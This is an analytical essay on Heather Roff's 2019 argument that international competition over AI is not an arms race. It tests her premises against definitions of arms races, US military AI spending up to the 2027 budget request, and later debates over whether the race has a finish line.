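# Heather Roff's argument that the AI arms race isn't one

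## What an arms race is, and how the term came to be used for AI

In 2019 Heather Roff, a researcher who had worked on autonomous weapons for years, argued that countries competing over artificial intelligence are not in an arms race, and that talking as if they were could make a real conflict more likely. Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine that Manhattan Project veterans founded in 1945, published her article online on April 29 and printed it in the May/June issue under the title "The frame problem: The AI 'arms race' isn't one". The magazine identified Roff as a University of Cambridge researcher. When the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, interviewed her later that year, she was a senior research analyst at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Lab and held fellowships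 at the Brookings Institution and Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

The article makes two claims, and either could be true without the other. The descriptive claim is that competition over AI is not an arms race. The consequence claim is that the arms-race frame, meaning describing this competition as an arms race whether or not it is one, leads to worse policy and a higher risk of conflict. Judging the descriptive claim requires first defining an arms race.

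### What counts as an arms race

Roughly, an arms race is a competition in which rival states build up military power unusually fast, each in response to the other. Samuel Huntington stressed this mutual response in a classic essay, reprinted in Huntington (1987), where he wrote that the two states' military preparations are "intimately and directly interrelated". He also left open whether arms races lead to war or take its place.

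The political scientist Michael Wallace gave a stricter definition in 1979, which Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) later used in the debate over AI. Wallace required that the military spending of two or more nations grow at the same time and at abnormal rates, well above the usual few percent a year, because of their rivalry and not unrelated domestic forces. The nations must also have "roughly comparable" capabilities and foreign and defense policies that depend heavily on each other. Under this definition, a state is not in an arms race merely because it buys new technology for its army, even if it has a particular rival in mind.

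Wallace (1979) needed a definition this exact to test, in *Arms Races and Escalation*, whether arms races make a serious dispute between major powers more likely to end in all-out war. He fitted curves to each power's arms spending to get a smoothed rate of increase, then multiplied the rates for the two parties to each dispute. The product is high only when both sides build up at the same time. If both states' spending grows by 10 percent, it is 100, but if one grows by 19 percent and the other by 1 percent, it is only 19. Wallace found that 23 of the 28 disputes that followed a simultaneous build-up became wars, compared with 3 of the 71 others.

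Sample's *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) recounts substantial criticism of both Wallace's index and his choice of disputes. The index also misses part of the definition, because a product of growth rates can show that two build-ups happened together but not that one caused the other. More important for Roff's argument, Wallace studied real build-ups, so even if his result holds, it is not evidence about what happens when people merely call something an arms race.

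The usual example of an arms race is the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Germany had been expanding its fleet methodically, and between 1905 and 1908 Admiral Tirpitz, the Kaiser and Chancellor Bülow began to challenge British sea power openly, according to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*. The Royal Navy had pioneered a new type of battleship, the Dreadnought, and both countries had to pay for them. According to the Churchill Archives Centre, the naval estimates of 1908 surprised the British cabinet, and the launch of the first German dreadnought that year spurred on a vigorous public campaign for more ships. The German government struggled to raise new revenue, and critics wanted it to put the army first again. Britain entered the war with 45 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers in service or under construction, against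 Germany's 26, according to 1914-1918-online's *The Making of a Naval Race*.

This fits Wallace's conditions well, though not perfectly. The German fleet had enthusiastic supporters at home, from the emperor to the educated middle class, and this is much the kind of domestic force Wallace wanted to exclude. The figures of 26 and 45 are also only loosely "comparable". If the textbook case needs some leeway to qualify, it would be unfair to apply the definition strictly to competition over AI.

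Unlike a battleship, AI is a general-purpose technology, which means that, like electricity, it has uses across most of an economy rather than in a single task. Scharre also compares it to the internal combustion engine and computer networks. Roff told the Carnegie Council that she understands AI as a suite of information-processing techniques directed at a goal. Several of her examples of good military uses were mundane, such as working through the backlog of security clearances or predicting when a piece of equipment will fail.

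States can have excellent reasons to compete over a general-purpose technology without building more weapons. Scharre illustrates this with the industrial revolution. In 1790 China made about a third of the world's manufactured goods, and Europe and India about a quarter each. By 1900 Europe's share was 62 percent, China's was 6 and India's less than 2. Industry gave Europe military power, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 percent of the world's land surface. The stakes of a technology race can therefore be as high as those of an arms race, or higher. Even if AI is only a general-purpose technology, that is no reason to worry less about who leads in it.

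Critics of the arms-race frame often replace it with the security dilemma, a situation in which steps one state takes for its own safety make other states less safe, so that they respond in kind. Robert Jervis gave the standard formulation in 1978. Charles Glaser pointed out that making a rival less secure is not obviously bad for the state that does it, since it may deter an attack. It becomes a problem when the rival responds and both end up no safer than before, or worse off.

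A security dilemma doesn't require a surge in spending. German interest in chemical weapons during the First World War grew partly out of fear of French work on poison gas. According to Scharre, the result was more suffering on both sides and no significant advantage for either. Robert Work, as US deputy secretary of defense, raised the same problem for AI when he asked how the United States would respond if its competitors handed decisions to machines that were faster than people, even if the decisions were bad. Scharre thinks "security dilemma" describes military competition over AI much more accurately than "arms race" does. A security dilemma can lead to an arms race but can also last for years without one, so showing that there is no arms race doesn't show that there is no danger.

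### From killer robots to national strategies

The phrase "AI arms race" reached a wide public through people who wanted to prevent one. On July 28, 2015, researchers at a large AI conference announced the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". They wrote that humanity had to choose between starting "a global AI arms race" and preventing one. Once a single leading country developed such weapons, they argued, a worldwide race would be all but certain. They predicted that every significant military would mass-produce autonomous weapons because, unlike nuclear ones, they need no costly or rare materials. The weapons would eventually reach the black market, and from there terrorists, dictators and warlords.

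An early copy of the open letter circulated by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2015) lists 20,171 signatures, including 2,981 from AI and robotics researchers. The total has since passed 34,000. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the letter, and newspapers including the Guardian and the New York Times covered it.

The letter used the term fairly carefully. It applied the term to a particular class of weapons, which included armed quadcopters that hunt for people but not cruise missiles or remotely piloted drones, and it described a race that might happen, not one under way. In July 2017 China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The same year Vladimir Putin said that the nation that leads in AI will "become the ruler of the world". Both were about leadership in a technology, not a stock of weapons, but the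 press used the term more loosely. Wired ran "For Superpowers, Artificial Intelligence Fuels New Global Arms Race" in August 2017, the Wall Street Journal ran "The New Arms Race in AI" in March 2018, and Bloomberg said in a video that November that China was winning.

Both promoters and opponents of military AI used the phrase "arms race". In 2018 Michael Griffin, then a US under secretary of defense, called for more investment and said, plainly as a complaint, that there might be an AI arms race, "but we're not yet in it". Two years later Will Roper, the Air Force's chief buyer, warned of falling behind in a "digital arms race with China". On the other side, AI researchers who called for a boycott of a Korean university in March 2018 accused it of helping to "accelerate the arms race" in autonomous weapons. Even people who disliked the phrase used it. *Killer Apps* (2019), an essay by Scharre,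 criticizes the "AI arms race" narrative as a mistaken view of the risks, but its subtitle is "The Real Dangers of an AI Arms Race". The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, posted it two weeks before Roff's article.

Andrew Imbrie and three colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied this talk in *Mainframes* (2020). They searched more than 4,000 English-language articles from 2012 to 2019 in Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs for what they called the competition frame. This was any description of AI development as a race between two or more actors, whether governments or companies, in military terms or not. Examples included "arms race", "Sputnik Moment", "supremacy in Europe", "battle for talent" and "AI rivalry". They then coded whether each use was meant to motivate a change in the status quo, explain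 the state of the world, or criticize the frame itself.

The number of articles using the arms race frame grew over the period, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015, the year of the open letter. Most uses were explanatory. A growing share were meant to motivate or criticize, and these were more common in Defense One, which carries opinion pieces, than in Reuters. In the United States, the people who used the frame to motivate came most often from the technology industry, the Senate and the Department of Defense. Abroad, they came notably from the French and Russian governments.

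I would not lean on the 2015 peak — it belongs to talk of competition in general.

The coding puts a company's "battle for talent" in the same category as a missile build-up, so use of the phrase Roff objects to may have followed a different trend. CSET was also not neutral, since the study cites Roff's article to support the view that the arms-race narrative "obscures more than it reveals".

A much larger follow-up, *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), used keyword searches on more than seven million articles from 2012 to 2020 and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. The competition frame's share again peaked in 2015, then dipped and leveled out. Specialist outlets had become more varied in how they wrote about AI, while general ones seemed to have converged on competition. The frame was rare overall, appearing 1,702 times in nine years and in 1.3 percent of AI articles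 in 2020. The largest single source was PR Newswire, which distributes companies' press releases. Although the database did not include the Wall Street Journal or the Washington Post, and the counts end two years before ChatGPT, they suggest that when Roff was writing, the arms-race frame was mostly a habit of politicians, officials and headline writers, and was rare in ordinary coverage of AI.

### Kania's article and the Bulletin's issue

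Elsa Kania had presented much of the descriptive case against the term a year before Roff, in *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race*, published in Defense One in April 2018. Kania wrote that AI is not a weapon or even a single technology, and that "arms race" is too simplistic a concept for something that people compare to electricity or the steam engine. She also argued that AI's effects on employment and inequality might matter more for security than any weapon.

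Yet Kania was clear that the United States, China and Russia were competing militarily. The Pentagon's Project Maven had begun to use algorithms in the fight against ISIS, and the Chinese military was working on swarms and on decision support for submarines. Kania thought traditional arms control was unlikely to work on this "so-called arms race", because private firms drive AI research and much of it is open. The ban on autonomous weapons that the signatories of 2015 had called for might also come too late. Kania preferred modest cooperation on safety, as in the Cold War, when the United States developed locks against the unauthorized launch of nuclear weapons and later shared the technology openly. Dropping the arms race frame can therefore weaken the case for a ban as well as the case for a build-up.

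The *Bulletin* gave the subject most of an issue. In *Dealing realistically with the artificial intelligence revolution*, the magazine's editor, Mecklin, called the common comparison with the nuclear arms race "misleading on many fronts", since AI is many technologies and most of its uses are probably not military. He had asked four experts for their views on the global competition. Brenda Leong of the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, wrote about the power facial recognition gives to large companies and governments, including democratic ones. The magazine did not require its writers to avoid the term "arms race", however. On the day Roff's article went online, it also posted *The possibility and risks of artificial general intelligence* (Torres, 2019), which calls an AI arms race "profoundly foolish" because rushing to build the first machine with general intelligence would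 compromise safety precautions.

Chris Demchak, a scholar of cyberspace, agreed with Roff in her contribution, "China: determined to dominate cyberspace and AI", that AI did not signal a new arms race. She saw an older competition between a rising China and the United States, which AI and other new technologies were speeding up, and she found it alarming. By Mecklin's account, she thought an authoritarian China bent on technological supremacy could threaten freedom of expression, human rights and democratic self-government around the world. She thought people who worried about an AI arms race should worry more about what China's rise would do to the existing global order. A reader could accept Roff's descriptive claim in full and still, after reading Demchak's article, want the United States to compete harder.

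## What Roff argued, premise by premise

Whether a reader should accept Roff's descriptive claim depends on the premises beneath it. Laid out in steps, her argument in the *Bulletin* runs as follows:

1. People use the term "AI" too loosely for it to guide policy.
2. AI is usually one component of a larger system, so it is better to speak of "AI +" and to say what the rest of the system is.
3. A component is not itself a weapon, although autonomous weapons can count as weapons.
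4. Competition in research, adoption and deployment across whole economies is therefore not an arms race.
5. Describing that competition in military terms risks policies that escalate rivalry and make conflict likelier.
6. The press should therefore drop the term, and policymakers should soberly appraise what AI can and cannot do.

The first four steps support Roff's claim that competition over technology, in war and across whole economies, is "not really an arms race". The fifth is that framing this competition in military terms risks policies that "could escalate rivalry between states and increase the likelihood of actual conflict", and the sixth is advice. Mecklin quoted both of these passages when he introduced the issue.

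### Automation, autonomy and AI

Roff explained her complaint about the word "AI" more fully in an essay that summer, *Artificial Intelligence: Power to the People* (2019). She thought scholars and policymakers treated automation, autonomy and AI as the same thing, and so talked past one another about the benefits and dangers.

Automation means that a machine carries out a task by itself, without deviating from it. D. S. Harder, a Ford engineer, coined the word in 1946, but Roff traced automation back to the printing press. Steam trains are an example of automation that needs no AI.

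Autonomy is harder to define. Some people call a system autonomous if it acts without an operator stepping in, but Roff pointed out that this also describes automated machines. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, used a much stricter definition. The system must "independently compose and select among different courses of action" using its knowledge of the world and itself, which takes some form of intelligence. Roff's own definition, which she gave to the Carnegie Council, is less demanding. It requires a system to do something on its own and have some freedom in doing it, however narrow.

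Her example of AI was tax software. A programmer writes the rules, and the program applies them when a user clicks "married". The program has no concept of marriage, and a person has to rewrite it when the tax code changes. Researchers call this "good old-fashioned AI". If it counts as AI, anyone who thinks AI is about to change warfare has to explain what is new. But if only systems that learn from data count, much of the automation people worry about isn't AI.

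This matters for an arms race because measuring one requires deciding what to count. In 1944, the Allies used anti-aircraft defenses against German V-1 flying bombs. Radar tracked the bomb, a computer calculated where to aim, and a proximity fuse set off the shell when it came close enough. People turned on the equipment and loaded the shells. Roff told the Carnegie Council in 2024 that this was the first use of autonomous weapons as people now think of them, but it would fall well short of the Defense Science Board's definition. Roff's own usage also varies somewhat. In her 2019 interview, she said that a system cannot be autonomous without AI, which fits the V-1 example only if a wartime gunnery computer counts as AI.

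If the term "AI" is too vague to support the claim that countries are in an AI arms race, however, it is also too vague to support the claim that they aren't. Roff's first premise is a good reason to ask narrower questions, but it does not help establish her broad conclusion in step 4.

### What "AI +" adds

Roff denied that AI is a weapon, as Kania had a year earlier. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, had already called AI an enabler and a general-purpose technology, and Roff made a similar point. She wrote that anyone who wants to apply AI needs computing power, expertise, data and an algorithm, and that most of the algorithms are decades old and easy to get. People will therefore apply AI almost everywhere, in every sector of the economy as well as in war.

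"AI +" adds a method, which is to ask of each use what the AI is part of and then who is competing over that. Roff told the Carnegie Council in 2019 that "you can't just say AI" and that useful applications would all be "married to other stuff", such as hardware, computing power and a well-designed user interface.

The other parts can decide whether a military system works at all. In her 2024 Carnegie Council interview, Roff dwelt on maintenance, which she called the boring part. Salt, sand and rust degrade sensors, and spare parts have to reach the front. A robot trained in Mountain View, California, will encounter things in a jungle that were not in its training. The US military already struggled to find enough people to test such systems, and Roff doubted that it could also find people to repair them in the field. If she is right, a country can lead in algorithms and still have worse weapons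 than its rival, and counts of research papers or AI models are a poor guide to military strength.

### One method in a scanner, a camera network and a drone

In image recognition, for example, developers give a program many labeled pictures, and it learns which patterns of pixels go with which label. They can then "freeze" the program so that it stops learning before anyone uses it. Given a new picture, it returns a label and an estimate of how likely that label is to be right. Developers can use the same method in a medical scanner, a surveillance network or an armed drone.

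AI in a medical scanner labels suspected tumors, and a doctor can check the labels. Companies compete to sell scanners, and countries may compete to be home to those companies. But a better scanner in Shanghai doesn't make anyone in Boston less safe, and Boston's hospitals may want to buy it. Medical regulation is therefore the right policy, and an imagined arms race would be a bad reason to skip clinical trials. Roff was hopeful about this use, but she cautioned in 2019 that nobody had yet tested it robustly in such trials.

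In the surveillance network, the label is a person's name. Suppliers compete for contracts here too, but the main stake is power over the people on camera, mostly the buyer's own citizens. Leong, as quoted by Mecklin, proposed controlling digital systems as earlier societies had reined in rampant industrialization. That points to privacy and human rights law. Matching a rival's purchases would make no sense, since a state does not protect its people from Chinese surveillance by watching them more closely itself. Roff allows in her *Artificial Intelligence* essay, however, that someone who sees such surveillance as a violation of rights might also expect it to destabilize the international system.

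When the armed drone labels an object "tank", an attack may follow. Here two militaries compete directly, because whichever finds and destroys the other's tanks first gains what the other loses. The appropriate policies are testing, limits on where and at what the drone may fire, and the legal review of new weapons that an additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires. Roff could accept a weapon that attacked only tanks, inside an area a commander had marked out, if it recognized the tank with, for example, 95 percent confidence. She did not think developers could train a system to recognize a combatant, because that depends on hostile intent, which takes too many forms.

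Real projects don't always fit neatly into Roff's categories. Project Maven used AI to process video from remotely piloted aircraft, which makes it a component in her sense rather than a weapon. Google's employees still objected to it as military work, and the company pulled out.

The scanner, the cameras and the drone also have more in common than their separate policies suggest, because a better way of training image classifiers would improve all three. A general who saw a rival's hospitals pull ahead in image recognition could reasonably wonder whether its drones had improved too. Asking "AI plus what?" helps a government choose the right regulator for each product, but it does not show that civilian progress is irrelevant to the military balance. This objection has become stronger since 2019, when Roff could describe learning systems as limited to the one task and domain they were trained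 on. Developers now sell single models that handle text, images and software.

### From "component" to "not an arms race"

Diehl and Lambach (2022), in *(K)ein „AI Arms Race“?*, a German essay on great-power rivalry, cite Roff for the view that AI is at most a component of weapon systems. They also note her concession that autonomous weapons do meet the criterion for a weapon. That concession leaves room for an arms race in autonomous weapons within a larger competition that is not itself an arms race. Roff's sentence about "all sectors of multiple economies and in warfare" describes that larger competition. Even if most of it is commercial, an arms race within it would be the part that mattered most for war.

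Such weapons already exist. In 2019 Roff named Israel's Harpy and Harop, which circle over an area and dive onto a target. In 2024 she described the Pentagon's Replicator Initiative as a plan to build hundreds or thousands of cheap autonomous systems for land, sea and air, to counter an adversary that could have as many. A plan to match a rival's numbers meets only part of the definition of an arms race, which also requires that the rival be building in response and that both sides be building unusually fast.

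Even this narrower question is hard to settle, partly because of Roff's history of the weapons. If the anti-aircraft guns of 1944 were autonomous, then so is much of modern missile defense, and states have been acquiring autonomous weapons for about 80 years. For the same reason, she doubted that military powers would sign any treaty against them, and she expected more from confidence-building measures between like-minded states. The open letter of 2015 avoided this problem by excluding cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones. Anyone looking for an arms race in autonomous weapons would first have to set a similar limit on which weapons count.

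A component that nobody would call a weapon can also contribute to an arms race. The Stanley Center's *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) recounts how steel and the internal combustion engine made tanks, submarines and airplanes possible. The dreadnoughts that Britain and Germany built against each other were steel ships with steam engines, and both countries also used steel and steam for their railways. Roff's premise explains why it would have been silly to say that the two countries were in a steel race, but they were still in an arms race.

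Wallace's definition is based on how fast military spending grows, whether the money goes to hulls or engines, so it would cover software too. The premise that AI is a component therefore shows only that "AI arms race" is a bad name for competition over AI in general. Rival militaries could still be racing with the help of AI, and whether they are depends on their budgets and forces.

### Why the consequence claim needs its own evidence

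Even if the descriptive claim is true, it does not follow that the wrong label does harm. Steps 1 to 4 are about what the competition is, whereas step 5 is about what people do after hearing it described in a certain way. People speak of a war on cancer, which is not a war, and this has not led to violence. An accurate label can also do harm, since two states that really are in an arms race may build weapons even faster once their leaders describe it that way.

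In Roff's sentence on the danger, military language leads governments to adopt certain policies, those policies sharpen the rivalry, and a sharper rivalry makes war more likely. To support the first causal link, one would need to find officials who chose a policy because they saw AI as an arms race and would otherwise have chosen differently. Later work offers some evidence of this kind, including *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), on AI regulation in the United States and China. The last link is much harder to test because wars between major powers are rare. Roff hedged accordingly, with "risks" and "could", which makes her claim easier to accept but also hard to refute.

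What would replace the military language also matters. In her 2024 interview, Roff criticized a broader "competition mentality": "If I don't do it, someone else will, so I better do it". She said this logic "justifies anything", and that whoever adopts it will give up a commitment to responsible AI to keep an edge. She was speaking of AI in general and went straight on to discuss the rivalry between technology companies.

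That reasoning does not depend on weapons. A newspaper that replaced "arms race" with "technology race" would be more accurate, but the mentality might not change. Evidence for the consequence claim as Roff put it in 2019 therefore has to show that military language does harm beyond what talk of competition already does.

Her advice does not all depend on that evidence. Her claim that the phrase is inaccurate would be enough to support her request to the press, since journalists have reason to drop an inaccurate phrase even if it is harmless. Her request to policymakers would hold even if the phrase were accurate. A government in a real arms race would be buying weapons in a hurry, so it would need a sober view of AI at least as much as a government that was not in one. Roff complained in 2019 that half the time the military and congressional leaders she talked to thought AI was something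 it was not. By 2024 she worried that companies were making promises to officials who lacked the technical knowledge to ask the right questions.

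## Whether competition over AI is an arms race

### Scharre's spending test

Roff's descriptive claim can be checked against military spending, which rises faster in an arms race. Scharre, who agreed with her, did this in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, using thresholds from Wallace. Military spending has historically grown by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grows by more than 10 percent, sometimes by 20 or 25. Scharre granted that the United States and China arguably meet Wallace's other conditions. But Bloomberg Government, a research service, had identified $5 billion of AI research and development in the US defense budget for 2020, about 0.7 percent of a total of more than $700 billion. Scharre concluded that this was nowhere near enough for an arms race and that the two countries were in a security dilemma.

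He admitted that the estimate was crude, because nobody can count AI systems the way they count ships. It also left out private investment, which was much larger. But most of that money doesn't go into weapons, so including it would have weakened the case for the word "arms".

Wallace's thresholds apply to growth in a country's total military spending, whereas 0.7 percent is AI's share of that spending in a single year, so the two cannot be compared directly. A small share can grow very fast, and Scharre did not say how large a share would have been enough. But even if the Pentagon had doubled its spending on AI research in 2021 and changed nothing else, its total budget would have grown by only 0.7 percent. AI spending was too small to cause an arms race by Wallace's measure, although one could have been under way for other reasons.

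Scharre did accept the term in a looser sense. Biologists speak of an arms race when predator and prey evolve in response to each other, so that both get faster and neither gains. He thought the competition in speed that worried Robert Work could take this form. Stock exchanges have had this problem with high-speed trading, but regulators can halt the market when prices move too sharply, and nobody can do that in a war.

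### The test on the 2027 budget

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $1.5 trillion for fiscal year 2027, which began this October. That was 42 percent more than the previous year's budget, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) reported that the request included $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and "contested logistics" (supplying forces under attack), four times the $13.4 billion sought for autonomous systems a year earlier. Another $21 billion was for munitions, counter-drone technology and advanced systems such as a drone that flies alongside crewed fighters. The request would raise funding for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which replaced the Replicator Initiative, from $225.9 million to as much as $54.6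 billion.

Congress seems unlikely to provide most of this. Most of the group's money depended on reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget measure by simple majority, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). Beinart's *Coons* (2026) reports that on November 23 Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee, said Congress was out of time for reconciliation and the total would probably be closer to $1 trillion. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of its draft bill, lists $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an extra $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group. The bill funds some drone purchases elsewhere, but those sums are small by comparison.

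The figures do not all measure the same thing, and the shares for 2026 and 2027 are my arithmetic.

| Fiscal year | What the figure covers | Amount | Share of military budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, estimate | AI research and development | $5 billion | 0.7% |
| 2026, request | Autonomous systems | $13.4 billion | about 1.3% |
| 2027, request | Autonomy, drones, contested logistics | $53.6 billion | 3.6% |
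| 2027, Senate draft | Drones and counter-drone systems | $6.2 billion | 0.6% |

On Scharre's measure, then, the answer depends on whether one looks at what the Pentagon wants or at what it is likely to get. He had not changed his mind by October 2025, when he told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that AI made up roughly 1 percent of the US defense budget. He called the rivalry an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to the military that learns to use the technology well. The 2027 request would probably have exceeded his 1 percent, though by less than the table suggests, because many drones have little AI in them. Scharre said that people still remotely controlled most of the drones in Ukraine.

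On Wallace's measure, growth of 42 percent would far exceed the threshold for an arms race. But if the total ends up between $1 trillion and $1.1 trillion, US military spending will be roughly level with the year before. That comparison counts last year's one-time reconciliation money as part of the normal budget, and growth looks much steeper without it. Pentagon officials described a proposed 22.6 percent rise in general funding, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* calls the bill the largest annual discretionary investment in defense in US history, after inflation. It also puts that investment at only 3.22 percent of GDP, substantially below the Cold War average. Wallace would also have smoothed the figures over several years, so he could not have decided whether there was an arms race from one unusual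 budget.

AI would not have been the main cause of the budget's growth, even at the level the Pentagon requested. The extra $40 billion or so for autonomy and drones is less than a tenth of the total increase. It would have raised the whole budget by just under 4 percent, about a normal year's growth in Wallace's terms. Any case for calling the 2027 request an arms race would rest mostly on other spending, such as missiles and ships.

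Both measures could miss an arms race in a single kind of weapon, since a government can spend much more on drones while it cuts something else. Growth in spending on the weapon itself is the best measure of such a race, and a fourfold increase in one year would certainly be abnormal. But an arms race needs two sides, and China publishes no comparable budget for military AI or autonomous weapons, so nobody can properly measure its spending growth from public figures. It is also unclear whether the United States is responding mainly to China. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney pointed to drone fighting in Ukraine when he explained the request to DefenseScoop, and the Senate committee named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea together.

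I think Scharre's conclusion survives for AI as a whole, but it is less secure for autonomous weapons than it was in 2021.

### Many arms races, or none

Roff and Scharre both relied on the premise that AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon. Michael Horowitz accepted that premise and drew nearly the opposite conclusion. In *The Algorithms of August* (Foreign Policy, 2018), he predicted "many AI arms races" rather than a single military contest between the United States and China, as countries and sometimes violent groups developed algorithms for particular tasks or adapted them from private companies. In 2016, private investment in AI in North America was already more than ten times what the US government spent on unclassified AI programs. Horowitz expected this investment to spread the technology widely, giving many more governments a reason to develop it on their own.

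Some of the disagreement is only about words, since Roff also examines one use of AI at a time in her "AI +" method. Her argument against a single arms race in "AI" does not rule out the smaller ones that Horowitz predicted.

Steven Weber, a political scientist, thought that only some general-purpose technologies produce races. In a late 2018 Cambridge University Press blog post, *Are the United States and China locking themselves into an Artificial Intelligence "arms race"*, he asked why anyone should see the two countries' rivalry over AI as more than "plain old commercial and economic competition". He answered that machine learning has strong first-mover advantages and positive feedback loops, which come partly from the technology and partly from what surrounds it, including skilled people, regulation and intellectual property. A country may also end up exporting raw data and importing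 the valuable products that others make from it, much as poor countries have done with raw materials. If Weber was right, a country that starts late may never catch up, and governments have reason to hurry even if no one is building a weapon.

Two law professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026), dispute the economics in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. They argue that AI products show few of the network effects that let a first mover keep a market. Customers switch between models according to price and convenience, and companies swap places at the top of the rankings from month to month. They concede that there are good arguments on both sides and that lasting advantages might still emerge. But even if Weber is right, he has shown only that the competition is a race for market share and economic growth, not an arms race.

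Three years before Roff's article, Edward Geist argued in the same magazine that a military AI arms race was "already well under way" because AI research had been tied to defense from early on (*It's already too late to stop the AI arms race*, 2016). Crispin Rovere also held, in 2020, that the arms race was real. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson described two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers, slowed only by financial and physical limits.

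A long history of military funding shows that armed forces want AI, but not that two of them are building up abnormally fast in response to each other. Diehl and Lambach add that the push in an arms race has to come from the military itself, whereas the contest over AI is largely about research at private technology companies. I find it harder to answer Geist's point that some of the riskiest military uses of AI do not select and attack their own targets. If he is right, anyone who takes Roff's concession as a reason to look for an arms race only in autonomous weapons could miss an important part of it.

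### Whether there is a finish line

Another criticism concerns the word "race". In December 2019, the presidential candidate Andrew Yang said in a televised debate that the United States might be losing the AI arms race to China. Pascal and Hwang (2019) then asked, in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, what the two countries were racing toward. Machine learning is a set of methods that can recognize objects or compose symphonies, and they thought it far from clear what it would mean for a nation to "win" at machine learning, or even to be better at it. They did want the United States to stay ahead in military AI, though they expected it to bring only incremental improvements for the foreseeable future.

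Arbel and Tokson go further, arguing that AI has no equivalent of the Moon landing, which ended the space race. A country could turn a temporary military lead into a permanent one only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research or threatening it into submission, and few people who talk about winning the race say they mean any of these.

The lack of a finish line is a good objection to the comparison with the Moon landing, but not to the term "arms race" in its usual sense. The naval race between Britain and Germany had no finish line either, and neither Huntington nor Wallace required one. Two countries can be in an arms race that nobody can win, and this may even be the usual situation.

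Arbel and Tokson's argument about knowledge is a stronger objection to the idea of racing. They argue that the leader in AI often helps its competitors advance, whereas a runner who speeds up leaves the others behind. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and the much smaller OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, which does extra computation before it answers. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. Competitors can also train a model on the outputs of a better one, which is called distillation. Anthropic has documented distillation campaigns by three Chinese companies that involved more than 16 million exchanges through about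 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

Some technologies do not spread like this. Leads in stealth aircraft, and in the lithography machines that make the most advanced chips, have lasted for decades. Arbel and Tokson reply that those leads depend on factories, huge investments and unwritten know-how, while advances in AI spread through papers, online access and people who change jobs. That is true of algorithms, but AI also runs on chips, and they acknowledge that much of the American lead before o1 rested on access to chips, data and capital. A country could therefore keep a durable lead through its hardware even if its algorithms spread.

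The main argument that the AI race has a finish line is that AI might improve itself. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) oppose racing but explain how this could happen. AI systems help to develop better AI systems, which are then better at developing the next ones, and the same loop may extend to designing and producing chips. They think the early stages may already be visible in the work of coding agents at AI companies. If the process became fast enough, it could quickly lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and give one state a decisive advantage over all others.

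Arbel and Tokson answer that the lead would last only if self-improvement were exponential, which they doubt. Technologies usually show diminishing returns, and each further gain in AI has so far needed a larger increase in computing power. Hardware, industrial capacity and electricity would eventually limit self-improvement, and China may have the advantage in some of these. A rival would catch up once its own systems also began to improve themselves.

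They disagree about how much a lead of a few months matters. Suppose a rival is always four months behind, as DeepSeek was with R1. If capability, measured on some scale, doubled every two years, the rival would have about nine-tenths of the leader's. If it doubled every month, the rival would have one-sixteenth. Information would leak to the rival equally fast in both cases, but it would not help much in the second. So we can't infer from how quickly companies copied each other in 2024 and 2025 whether they could do so during rapid self-improvement.

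A large lead in AI would also have to become a military lead. Some analysts fear that a superintelligence could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defense. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such efforts and would be hard even for a superintelligence to overcome. Arbel and Tokson point out that many of China's nuclear systems are not networked, which makes them hard to hack. The race could therefore have a finish line, but only with both very fast self-improvement and a way around nuclear weapons.

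### Whether speed pays

In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts asks whether a country should want to cross the finish line first, even if there is one. She writes that people plainly are racing to build AI, but that this does not make going fast their best move, even if they care only about themselves. She compares them to chess champions who play furiously at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. She also compares them to rival cities that each hurry to drag a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies can get one. The horses may hold treasure or enemy soldiers, and the neighbors' hurry is a poor reason for a city to speed up.

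Suppose each project to build superintelligence has an independent 20 percent chance of killing everyone. If a rival already has one project, starting a second raises the total risk from 20 to 36 percent. Joining makes sense only if the chance of beating the rival is worth the extra 16 percentage points. Britain faced no such tradeoff when it was building battleships in 1908. Another dreadnought might have been a waste of money, but it would not have threatened Britain itself.

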